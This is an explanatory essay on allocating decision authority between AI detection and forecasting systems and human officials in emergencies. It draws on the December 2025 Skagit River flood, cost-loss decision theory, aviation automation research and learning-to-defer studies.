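# Allocating decision authority between AI detection systems and humans in emergencies

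## Who decides what when an alarm sounds

Emergency warning systems link instruments, software and people in a chain that begins with a physical sign of danger, such as a rising river or a tremor, and ends with people taking shelter or moving away. Software has run parts of that chain for decades. More recently, developers have added artificial intelligence (AI) programs that learn from past data to spot smoke in a camera image or forecast a storm. These programs often work faster than a duty officer can, which raises the question of decision authority, the right to commit an organisation or the public to an action such as sending an alert, ordering an evacuation or stopping a train. The software or a person could hold that right, or a rule agreed before the emergency could determine the action.

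An emergency usually involves more than one decision. A flood on the Skagit River in Washington State in December 2025 involved at least six, and authority over them was split among different bodies.

### One flood, decision by decision

River gauges measure the water's height and transmit it automatically, but someone has to judge whether an odd reading comes from the river or from a broken instrument. In the United States, this job falls largely to the local forecast offices of the National Weather Service, the federal weather agency. Under the agency's *Water Resources Services Program Management* (2020), staff at these offices check incoming data and notify a regional River Forecast Center when a gauge looks wrong.

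The River Forecast Center makes the forecast by running numerical models of the river basin, using data on temperature, rainfall, snowpack, soil conditions, reservoir operations and predicted rain. Forecasters may edit the national rain forecast for local conditions before it goes into the model, so even the model's output can reflect human judgement. In December 2025, the rain forecast was the unstable input. *Quick Look at the AR Presently Impacting the Pacific Northwest* (2025), from CW3E, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, reported that the forecast position of the atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air) had moved slightly north over two days. That shift changed the river forecasts across Washington.

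The local forecast office decides separately whether to issue a warning. At 10:15 p.m. on 8 December, the National Weather Service upgraded its flood watch near the town of Concrete to a flood warning (Skagit County, 2025). According to the service, a warning is meant to give people enough time to get out of harm's way, but it does not require anyone to leave home. The service shares the task of giving people that time with emergency managers and local government.

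Evacuation belonged to the county and the cities. On 9 December Skagit County told people in low-lying areas to prepare. The next morning the county recommended that upriver towns leave, and later that day it moved to "Level Three – Go" for the whole 100-year floodplain, the land that a flood with a 1% chance in any year would cover. Mount Vernon published a notice of its own, which appears in My Everett News' *The City of Mount Vernon Issued Evacuation Notice* (2025). The county's successive notices carried these forecasts of the main crest, the river's highest level:

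| Notice | Concrete | Mount Vernon | County's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December, first | 36.98 ft | 36.34 ft | Expect a major flood |
| 9 December, update | 40.65 ft | 36.91 ft | Prepare for possible evacuation |
| 10 December, morning | 47.62 ft | 41.54 ft | Upriver towns should leave |
| 10 December, later | 46.13 ft | 42.13 ft | Everyone in the floodplain should leave now |
| Actual crest, 11–12 December | 41.1 ft | 37.73 ft | |

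The final order covered 75,000 residents, according to *Understanding Current and Future Skagit Flood Risk Through New Modeling Capabilities* (Swinomish Indian Tribal Community, Skagit River System Cooperative and Skagit Climate Science Consortium, 2026). The river broke records, but by much less than forecast.

Part of the reason is that yet another party was making decisions. *Army Corps of Engineers temporarily takes over Skagit River dams* (Ryan, 2025) reported that the Corps, the federal engineering agency, took control of two hydropower dams from the utilities that own them. Ross Dam held back 99% of the water flowing into its reservoir. The Corps's preliminary estimate was that the operation lowered the downstream peak by 4 to 5 feet. *Updated BalancedWx Special* (2025), from the weather newsletter Balanced Weather, had at first called the gap between the forecast and the actual peak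 a worrying forecast error. Its writer then retracted this, explaining that the forecast had prompted the dam operation, which in turn made the forecast look wrong.

At Mount Vernon the numbers fit that account well, since adding 4 or 5 feet to the actual crest gives a range that includes the forecast of 42.13 feet. But the Weather Service's models take reservoir operations as an input, and DVIDS's *USACE battles historic flooding, manages five dams to protect communities*, a release on the US military's media service, described the Corps as already regulating both dams while forecasters still expected an unprecedented flow. The forecast may therefore have already included some of the dams' effect, in which case part of the gap was a real forecasting error. Anyone who scores warnings against later events will run into this problem, because a good warning can change the outcome.

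Giving the all-clear took longest. The river crested at Mount Vernon at 12:15 a.m. on Friday 12 December, above the record set in 1990. OPB's *Long path to recovery ahead for areas hit by Washington's record floods* (2025) reports that early that morning authorities told thousands of people in Burlington to leave immediately because a slough, a side channel of the river, had overflowed. They let some return within hours. Skagit County said that day that other residents could go home if the route was open and the house was dry. Then, with more storms approaching and dikes and levees under strain, the county put the entire floodplain on "Level 2 – Get Set". The county lifted the last flood evacuation notices on 18 December, but eight homes in the town of Concrete stayed under notice for landslides.

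A falling gauge reading was not enough to decide any of this. The University of Washington's *Just how big were the December 2025 floods?* explains that levees are often at greater risk of failing when high water persists. A gauge in the main channel also does not measure conditions in a slough, on a road or on a hillside.

This story involves advice, authority and responsibility, which people tend to confuse. Advice informs a decision without binding anyone, authority is the right to make the decision, and responsibility means having to answer for the result. The River Forecast Center advises the local forecast office, which has authority over the warning. That warning is in turn advice to the county. Responsibility usually follows authority. During the Texas floods of July 2025, for example, the Weather Service issued an urgent warning at 4:03 a.m., and PBS later reported scrutiny of local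 officials over missing evacuation orders.

Responsibility is harder to assign when AI is involved in the decision. *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, Shams's review of 27 sources, found it unclear whether developers, policymakers or frontline staff are responsible for harm from an AI-enabled decision. A program can hold authority in the practical sense that its output sets off the siren, but because it cannot answer to an inquiry, responsibility has to fall on somebody who built it, bought it or left it switched on.

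### What the software can offer

An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and flags departures from them. A detector for a river gauge might use years of data from quiet hours to learn to predict the next reading from the last few, recent rain and gauges upstream. Each hour it subtracts the prediction from the actual reading and divides the difference by the typical size of its errors (their standard deviation). It raises a flag if the result passes a threshold that the designers chose. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3.3 standard deviations in either direction gives a false alarm in about one quiet hour in 1,000. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms.

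An emergency manager learns from a flag only that something is unusual. The cause might be a flood, a log resting against the sensor or a technician's visit. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, leaves people to interpret flagged anomalies for now, because they know the local context.

A forecasting model estimates how a situation will develop. Conventional flood models use equations for how rain and snowmelt run off the land and down the channel, which hydrologists adjust until the results match past floods. Machine-learned models fit the relation between past weather and past flow directly, with few or no such equations. Both kinds predict how high the water will rise, where and when, which gives the manager some lead time, the interval between the forecast and the event. Mount Vernon,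 for example, had nearly three days' notice of a major flood.

The county's notices gave crests to a hundredth of a foot, but the forecast for Concrete rose by more than 10 feet in 24 hours. The Weather Service's short-range river forecasts typically give a single value, which doesn't show how uncertain it is. An ensemble forecast does show this. Forecasters run the model many times with slightly different inputs and use the share of runs in which the river overtops a levee as the probability of that outcome. These probabilities are most useful if they are calibrated, so that floods follow about 30% of the forecasts that gave a 30% chance. SAPEA warns that AI models can be overconfident, especially when conditions have shifted away from their training data, and crises are rare in that data.

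Neither kind of software covers everything an evacuation decision depends on. SAPEA gives the example of a satellite image, which may show how far floodwater has spread but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water.

### The arithmetic of rare events

When emergencies are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one hour in 10,000 has a real emergency, and a detector sounds in 99% of those hours and 0.1% of quiet hours. Over a million hours, it will catch 99 of the 100 emergency hours and sound about 1,000 false alarms in the 999,900 quiet hours. So 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms, or 9%, will be real.

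In general, if *p* is the share of hours with an emergency, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate in quiet hours, then

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9.0% to about 50%, while catching every emergency would raise it only to 9.1%. At the original rate, one gauge gives about nine false alarms a year, which is tolerable, but a control room with 100 such gauges would get more than two a day.

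The alarm is still useful, because it raises the estimated probability of an emergency 900-fold, to 9%. The detector's silence is also very informative, since there is an undetected emergency in only about one silent hour in a million. A 9% chance may well justify waking a hydrologist, but whether it justifies moving 75,000 people depends on the likely consequences of acting and of waiting.

The 9% figure also applies only to an average hour. During a severe storm, perhaps one hour in ten is a real emergency, and by the same formula 99% of alarms are real. This assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%, which is optimistic because storms also clog and break sensors. In ordinary weather, a second alarm from an equally good detector would raise the probability from 9% to 99%, provided that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Two gauges that share a faulty radio link don't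 meet this condition, and neither does a person who checks an alarm by looking again at the reading that caused it. Human review adds most when the reviewer has other evidence, such as a camera, a phone call or a gauge upstream.

### Stages of automation and positions of the human

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives engineers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate any one of these heavily and leave the next to people. On the Skagit, machines did most of the gathering and much of the analysis, and people chose what to do. The last stage was partly automated, with electronic alerts alongside National Guard members who, OPB reported, went from door to door.

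Arguments about letting AI decide are mostly about the third stage, but automating the first two also changes the work of whoever still has to choose. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it. SAPEA accepts that the stages map cleanly onto crisis work, but objects that models of this type assume a single operator in a stable setting, whereas a crisis involves many people and machines at once. On the Skagit, the Weather Service, a county, several cities, the Corps and two utilities were all involved. SAPEA argues that handing more to the software in such a setting can make performance worse if people lose track of the situation or of one another.

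A second set of terms describes the human's role while the system runs. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. For example, DisasterResponseGPT, a language-model system surveyed in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), drafts response plans within seconds and leaves people to validate them. With a human on the loop, the software acts within set limits while a person supervises and can stop it. This works only if the supervisor notices problems in time. With a human out of the loop, nobody has a routine role, though someone can usually still switch the system off. European law restricts this arrangement for high-risk uses.

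The labels don't show whether the person approving a recommendation can understand or question it, and SAPEA notes that approval means little if they can't. The labels also fit awkwardly with a pre-agreed trigger, a threshold that people set beforehand and that starts an action when it is crossed. In Mount Vernon, for example, the Division Street Bridge closes when the Skagit reaches 36 feet. A crew may still have to put out the barriers, but people made the decision earlier, when they had time to debate it. It is still unclear which position suits which emergency task. SAPEA found that there is apparently no evidence yet on adequate levels of control in crisis management, although there is a good deal of work on weapons, vehicles and health care.

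That gap makes older systems worth studying. The bridge rule is not AI, and SAPEA's definition excludes fixed if–then rules. Many automatic warning systems, including those that send earthquake alerts or stop trains, also use algorithms that engineers wrote by hand. Their records still bear on who should decide, because an alert sent without anyone's approval can be false or late however the software produced it, and the arithmetic of rare events applies to both. The comparison is weakest for unprecedented events. An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out what it will do at a river level never seen before, which is much harder with a model trained on past levels.

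## Decision theory: when to act on an alarm and when to wait for a person

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to get from the probability that an alarm is real to a decision about acting on it. Meteorologists have used one of its simplest tools, the cost-loss model, since the 1960s to work out what forecasts are worth. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, sets it out as follows. Protective action costs an amount *C* whether or not the event happens. An event that strikes without protection causes a loss *L*. With neither action nor event, nobody loses anything. If the event has probability *p*, acting costs *C* for certain and not acting costs *pL* on average, so acting is cheaper when

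*p* > *C* / *L*.

*L* includes only the losses that action can prevent. If a flood will ruin houses whether or not people leave, the value of the houses should not affect the decision to evacuate. Stephenson gives the example of protecting against a hazard such as freezing days, where the cost of protection, *C*, is a tenth of *L*, a ratio typical for users of weather warnings. Those users should act whenever the chance of a freeze exceeds 10%, even though many of their precautions will turn out to be unnecessary.

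### The price of waiting for a person

The cost-loss rule compares acting with doing nothing, but an emergency manager can usually also ask someone to check the alarm. Checking identifies some false alarms but takes time, and protective action is often worth less when it starts late.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that acting on a false alarm costs 1 unit and that acting at once on a true one saves 20, after paying for the action (so *C* is 1 and *L* is 21). If the alarm is right with probability *q*, acting at once is worth

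20*q* − (1 − *q*) = 21*q* − 1.

That is positive when *q* is above 1/21, or 4.8%, as the cost-loss rule requires. Now suppose that a review takes 20 minutes, after which acting on a true alarm saves only 14, and that the reviewer passes 95% of true alarms and 30% of false ones. Sending the alarm for review is worth

0.95 × 14*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) = 13.6*q* − 0.3.

This is positive above about 2.2%, and acting at once becomes the better choice above about 9.5%. The manager should therefore ignore the alarm below 2.2%, have someone review it between 2.2% and 9.5%, and act immediately above 9.5%.

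| Chance that the alarm is right | Value of acting at once | Value of reviewing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.79 | −0.16 | Ignore |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.38 | Review |
| 9% | 0.89 | 0.92 | Review, narrowly |
| 15% | 2.15 | 1.74 | Act |
| 50% | 9.50 | 6.50 | Act |

The river-gauge detector's alarms were real 9% of the time, a probability just inside the range for review. A second, independent alarm raised the probability to 99%, far above that range.

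These limits depend heavily on how much the delay reduces the saving. If review were instantaneous, acting afterwards would still save 20, and review would be the best choice for any alarm with a probability between 1.6% and 41%. If the delay cut the saving to less than about 6.3, review would not be the best choice at any probability.

The harm from a delay can also depend on when it happens. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) compared a video game, in which a late decision lowered the score by degrees, with a simulated conveyor belt, on which a decision was useless once a part had reached the point where the belt divides. On the conveyor, the most accurate controller did no worse with delays of up to 380 milliseconds, just short of the 400-millisecond deadline. A spreading fire is more like the game, while a town whose only road out will flood at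 a certain hour is more like the conveyor. Twenty minutes of review may do that town no harm in the morning, but in the afternoon it may leave residents no time to get out.

Whether to wait for a person also depends on how many alarms need review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that pass questions to human experts, treats the penalty for consulting an expert as dependent on the experts' workload. If three gauges sound together and one hydrologist spends 20 minutes on each, the third review takes an hour to arrive. Storms set off many alarms at once, so reviews take longer to arrive during storms.

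A designer also has to decide what the system does if the reviewer never answers. In the example, acting on an unreviewed alarm after 20 minutes is worth 14*q* − (1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 6.7%. If *q* is between 6.7% and 9.5%, the system should ask a person but act if it gets no reply. If *q* is between 2.2% and 6.7%, it should ask and act only if the reviewer confirms the alarm. This assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to be unreachable during a real emergency than during a false alarm, which is doubtful if the emergency has brought down the telephone network.

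All of this depends on *q* being correct. Suppose a model puts the probability at 15% when the truth is 5%, which can easily happen when conditions differ from those in its training data. Under the rule, the manager acts at once, which is worth 0.05, when a review would have been worth 0.38. The opposite mistake does about as much harm. If the model gives 5% and the truth is 15%, the manager orders a review worth 1.74 when acting at once would have been worth 2.15. Review does reduce the loss when the model's probability is far too high. If the true probability is only 1%, acting at once loses 0.79 and reviewing loses 0.16.

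### Emergencies that raise no alarm

The calculation begins when an alarm sounds, so it doesn't cover emergencies that the detector misses. A better reviewer doesn't help in these cases either, because there is no alarm to review. Responding to them requires a person who is authorized to act without an alarm.

That person can apply the same threshold to other evidence, but has to decide how much weight to give the detector's silence. Suppose a resident phones to report water in the street, and the duty officer, before looking at the gauge, puts the chance of a flood at 30%. If the detector misses 1% of floods and rarely gives false alarms, its silence lowers the probability to about 0.4%, too low to justify even a review. But if the detector misses half of all floods of this kind, the probability falls only to about 18%, nearly four times the threshold for acting. (Both figures assume that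 the caller's and the detector's errors are independent.) A rule that prevented the officer from acting when the detector was silent would be sensible in the first case and dangerous in the second, and the officer may not know which case it is.

People who have the authority to act without an alarm may still act too late. In an experiment reported in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005), 20 students used a car's automatic cruise control. For seven trials, the system correctly alerted them whenever the vehicle ahead braked too hard for the cruise control to handle. On the next trial the alert failed to sound, and the students were significantly slower to respond. They still had full authority to brake, but they had come to rely on the alert to know when to do so.

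### The rejected take-off

The harm from delay changes as an emergency develops, so the best holder of decision authority may also change. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, worked this out for an aircraft that loses an engine while accelerating down the runway. The pilot must either abort the take-off or continue, climb and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue otherwise. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the weather, the length of the runway and other factors.

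The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin braking. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a probability model of this moment in which the sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure, and may also hesitate because they can't tell whether the alert is right. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the circumstances. Inagaki then compares the expected loss, given an alert, when the pilot is in charge and when the computer is.

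Whether the pilot or the computer should have authority to abort a takeoff depends partly on how close the plane is to V1, the highest speed at which it can still safely abort. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the situation.

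The reasoning is similar to that of the 20-minute review, but the pilot has only seconds. At low speed, plenty of runway remains, so a pause adds little risk and gives the pilot a chance to recognise a false alert. Near V1, a pause can take the aircraft past the speed at which it can safely stop, after which aborting is a mistake, even though it would have been correct a moment earlier.

Inagaki also examined how the pilot could keep authority throughout. An "Engine failure" message means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to translate it into an action and can make errors in doing so. His analysis showed that the pilot could always keep authority only if the display gave the action itself. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested this and found that a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better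 than the conventional caution. However, "Abort" can become wrong almost as soon as it appears, which they argued could affect pilots' trust in the system and confidence in themselves. According to Inagaki, their experiments also showed that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority move between pilot and computer.

A take-off suits this kind of analysis unusually well because the crew knows V1 before the aircraft moves and chooses between two well-defined actions. In a flood, nobody knows exactly when the last road out will become impassable, so any rule that handed authority to software at that moment would have to rely on an uncertain forecast of when it will come.

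### Letting the machine initiate the transfer

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that safety sometimes requires the machine to take over without being asked, although engineers often start from the principle that a human must keep final authority over automation. Their main example is a car whose computer detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and that its own driver has not reacted. The computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

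A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, recognises that the driver is doing nothing, and gets a response from the driver in time. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the probability of success is

P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds).

Automatic braking removes the last term, the driver's chance of responding. With illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.8, a warning would prevent 74% of the accidents and automatic braking 93%. Braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because that chance can't exceed 100%. Neither design helps if the computer fails to recognise the danger.

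But the measure counts only the accidents prevented. Although the two designs are equally likely to intervene wrongly on a clear road, an unnecessary warning is annoying, while unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. A designer choosing between them must also weigh the harm from each error. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a general criterion for this, which compares the expected value of relying on the human and on the machine. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the probability of a failure, and the benefit or harm from right and wrong decisions.

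Inagaki and Sheridan also point out that a computer can reduce its false alarms by waiting for more data, but that it can't wait as long if it can only warn as it could if it were able to act, because the driver needs time to react. In any warning system, requiring human approval may therefore push designers to make alarms go off earlier and on weaker evidence, which gives the human more false alarms to check.

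Another argument for machine-initiated transfer is that the person may be unable to hand over control. Inagaki cites the systems engineer William Rouse, who observed that someone with enough spare attention to instruct an automated aid could probably do the task without it. In the extreme case, nobody can respond. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes a 1999 Learjet crash in South Dakota in which both pilots had been unresponsive for nearly four hours after the cabin lost pressure.

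A conscious and trained crew may also reject good advice. In July 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany although both carried a system that detects approaching aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. According to Inagaki, one crew descended as instructed, and the other descended despite being told to climb. The system had no authority to make either crew comply. Dividing authority over a coordinated plan is also dangerous because an instruction that is safe if both crews follow it may not be safe if only one does.

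The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviewed in 2003 is mixed. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to turn on the automation. Harris and colleagues found that leaving the choice to people could work less well when workload changed abruptly, and that tired participants were less likely to turn on automation they were supposed to use. Of these conditions, abrupt workload changes and fatigue most resemble a long night in an emergency control room.

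A system can also do something between asking permission and taking over. On Sheridan's ten-level scale, which Inagaki uses, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the human. A ground-collision system for combat aircraft works at level 6. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated levels 5 to 7 for an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 put the least mental load on the operator, so the best level depended on which of the two the designer wanted to minimise.

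Whether people accept a takeover seems to depend on what it does. Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking. The drivers were less happy with a system that stopped them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, even though it made no mistakes and prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that acts when they have failed to, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose a compromise in which the steering wheel stiffens but a determined driver can still turn it.

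The argument for letting software take over from a person is much stronger when the software sends an alert because the duty officer hasn't responded than when it blocks the officer's evacuation order because its own forecast shows no danger. In the first case, it completes a neglected task. In the second, it forbids an action and removes the only protection against events it has missed.

In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett argues that a human who delegates a task cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, and that people are bad at watching a machine and waiting for it to fail. Inagaki and Sheridan, by contrast, argue that if there was too little time for anyone to act, it may be unwise to blame the operator just because the operator formally had authority. Both positions count against having a person nominally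 approve every alert with only seconds to do it.

### Learning to defer

Pritchett also complains that most automated systems can't recognise their own limits and call for help. Machine-learning researchers work on this problem under the name "learning to defer", an approach that *Predict Responsibly* (2017) helped to found. They try to train models to decide which cases to handle and which to pass to a person.

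Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, explain learning to defer, the usual method for deciding when a model should pass a case to a person. An ordinary classifier chooses among fixed labels, such as "flood" and "no flood". Learning to defer adds the option "ask the human", which carries a penalty. Training on past cases with known answers adjusts the model to reduce the combined penalty for its errors and deferrals. The larger the penalty for deferring, the more likely an error must be before the model defers. The simpler alternative is to train the classifier normally, estimate its uncertainty separately and send a case to a person whenever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

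The trained version works only if the model can still classify cases, and still predict which ones it will get wrong, when future cases differ from past ones. Wundram and Baumgartner tested this with about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, some of which showed glaucoma. They compared two learned methods with five based on uncertainty, first on ordinary test images and then on images with added blur or visual noise.

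If a method defers the right cases, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise. With the learned methods, accuracy rose at first, then fell once the model deferred more than about 15% or 40% of images, depending on the method. One of these methods had learned the shortcut of deferring mostly images that showed disease, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On noisy images it did even worse, sending the human the images it would have classified correctly and keeping those it would have misclassified. Some, but not all, of the uncertainty-based methods did better. None of the models classified photographs from an unfamiliar camera well enough for a test of deferral to be informative.

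The result comes from only two learned methods tested on eye scans, so it may not hold for flood gauges. But the difficulty is general, because a model trained without examples of a certain kind of flood has had no opportunity to learn to refer such floods to a person.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will exceed 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They assign illustrative losses of 100 to a missed hot day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a human review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/100, and a prediction of "hot" when that chance exceeds 1/3. A single cut-off for uncertainty could not reflect this difference.

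Human reviewers make mistakes, and Yu and colleagues show that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model *on the cases sent for review*. A person who is less accurate than the model overall may still improve accuracy, because the cases sent for review are the hardest ones for the model. In their data, the reviewer had to be correct about 93% of the time to improve accuracy.

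More elaborate methods did not necessarily do better. On days from the same river, a simple rule that sent low-confidence predictions to a person had a loss of 0.416 units a day. The researchers' own method, which combined six signals to estimate the risk of error, ranked likely errors slightly better but had a loss of 0.567. Two simplified versions of learning to defer had losses above 1, worse than the 0.596 of a fully automatic system with a well-chosen threshold.

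For unfamiliar conditions, Yu and colleagues added a check that measures how far each day's data lie from the training data. Beyond a certain distance, the system treats the prediction as having at least a 50% chance of being wrong, even if the estimated chance is lower. At the costs they used, that usually means sending the prediction to a person. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case. Reviewing everything was the lowest-cost policy at eight of the ten, but only if the reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number. The calculation also assigned a fixed cost to each review and no cost to delay. In an unprecedented flood, a system like this would correctly flag the conditions as unfamiliar, but it would then send every alarm in the region to the same few people while the water was rising.

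Most work on learning to defer also assumes that the human is always equally reliable. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that fatigue and cognitive biases make reliability vary, and propose a model that uses the expert's recent record to decide whether to defer. It outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. It would be harder to use in an emergency control room, where feedback may come too late for anyone to know during the night whether the hydrologist's last three judgements were right.

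### Disputed costs and shifting authority

The most obvious objection to these calculations is that people disagree about the costs. In the worked example, with no option to review, the threshold for action is 4.8%. If a timely response saves 100 units instead of 20, the threshold drops to 1%, and if it saves 5, it rises to 17%. The 9% alarm would justify action at the first two thresholds but not the third. The costs also fall on different people. A shop owner loses a day's trade in a needless evacuation, while a family on low ground bears the risk of staying. Inagaki and Sheridan note that no single alarm threshold will satisfy drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. A public siren has a similar problem because it has to use one threshold for a whole town.

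The rule can still be used in reverse, to infer how officials weigh losses against costs from the probability at which they act. Officials who order an evacuation at a 5% chance of flooding are acting as though the avoidable loss is at least 20 times the cost of evacuating. If they state that ratio, the public can dispute it before the next flood.

A deeper objection is that lives and money have no common measure, so they shouldn't be added together. The usual reply is that any threshold implies some exchange rate, since a county that refused to put a price on safety would have to evacuate on every alarm. This shows that officials can't avoid trade-offs, but not that they should settle them by minimising average loss. An evacuation can itself kill frail patients, and whether it is acceptable to put them at risk for the sake of others depends on fairness as well as total losses.

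Even when all losses are financial, minimizing the average loss may be the wrong goal. Stephenson considered a decision-maker who mainly wants to avoid ruinous total losses. For a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, average losses were lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8% of quiet days, while the risk of very large losses was lowest at 23%. On the accuracy curve he assumed, moving from 8% to 23% raises the share of events caught from just under half to about three-quarters. The gap between the two false-alarm rates widens for rarer events, so an authority that fears catastrophe should accept many more false alarms than it would under the simple rule.

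Public reaction to false alarms, by contrast, favors a higher threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004) modified the cost-loss model so that people become less likely to comply as false alarms accumulate. Under that assumption, forecasters can do better by warning only at probabilities above the cost-loss ratio. The direction and size of the adjustment therefore depend on how strongly false alarms reduce compliance and how much worse a disaster is than a series of smaller losses, neither of which can be determined from the detector's accuracy.

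Another objection to shifting authority between people and machines is that people can lose track of who is in charge or what the machine is set to do. Inagaki describes the crash of an Airbus near Strasbourg in the early 1990s, in which the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but the computer was set to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land anyway without properly cancelling the command. The computer treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and countered it, the pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

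Frequent handovers cause problems even without a conflict of this kind. Inagaki cites an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which control of a tracking task switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Very short cycles disrupted performance. A probability that hovers around 9.5% could have the same effect in a control room, with the system requesting approval one minute and acting alone the next. Designers could reduce this by requiring the probability to move past 9.5% by a clear margin before authority changes hands, though authority would then sometimes stay with the wrong party for a while.

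Inagaki, Itoh and Moray proposed adding a "level 6.5" to Sheridan's scale, for emergencies in which the machine must act immediately. At this level, the machine tells the human what it is doing as it starts to act, which leaves no time for a veto. In a flood, that announcement would have to reach the county, the cities and the dam operators as well as the duty officer, since any of them might otherwise issue a conflicting order.

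## Why models trained on past events can fail on new ones

The choice between action and review depends on probabilities from models trained on past events. An emergency may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. This can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one often does not help with another.

### Too few floods, and too much rain

Records contain few disasters. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of physics tests for river models, illustrates the problem with a count. It describes a river basin by six quantities, three for the weather and three for the water in its soil, snow and ground. Dividing each quantity into ten levels gives a million combinations. Forty years of daily records, or 14,610 days, can include at most 1.5% of them.

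Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) tested how scarce data affects flood forecasts in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries memory from one day to the next, on ten years of records from 196 Swiss river basins. They measured flow as a depth of water spread over the basin, so that it could be compared directly with rainfall. The largest flood in the training data reached 183 mm in a day, but the trained network never predicted more than 60 mm.

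Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The network's forecast is a constant *b* plus a weighted sum of 64 internal signals, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Whatever the weather, therefore,

forecast < *b* + |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₆₄|,

where the *w*s are the weights. Training sets these numbers, and here the limit averaged 73 mm. Flow exceeded it on only 66 days, about 0.01% of the training data. Fitting those days better would have reduced the average error very little and might have spoiled the forecasts for ordinary ones. Baste and colleagues couldn't establish whether this, noisy data or something else was mainly responsible.

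A separate problem is that the network responds too weakly to rain heavier than any in its training data. The wettest day in the Swiss training data brought 234 mm. When the researchers fed in a plausible storm of 304 mm, the network predicted its maximum of 60 mm, and even an implausible 1,000 mm a day for several days did not raise the prediction further. Its internal gates, which control how much new information enters its memory, blocked most of the extra rain. In the three basins with the strongest response, 39% more rain raised the forecast peak by only 6%. In real basins, peak flow tends to rise by a larger percentage than rainfall, because saturated ground sheds a larger share of the rain.

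A ceiling like this matters a great deal if software can act alone. If a town sets its siren to sound at a forecast of 80 mm, this network could never set it off. A siren set at 40 mm might still sound in time, even though the forecast would badly understate the flood.

Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in a publicly released LSTM from the same line of models as a global flood-forecasting system. When they scaled a storm up to ten times its size, the model predicted that only 35 mm of the 526 mm of added rain would run off, although the soil could hold just 320 mm. The basin was imaginary and some inputs were stand-ins, so the operational system may do better. Models can also fail without hitting a ceiling. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) shows several neural networks that fit the same data almost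 perfectly but behave arbitrarily outside its range.

### The same reading, a different outcome

Sometimes every reading is within the normal range, but the same readings now precede a different outcome. After a wildfire strips the vegetation from a hillside, an amount of rain that did no harm the year before can send mud into the houses below. A model that learned the relation between rain and runoff before the fire would not raise its forecast.

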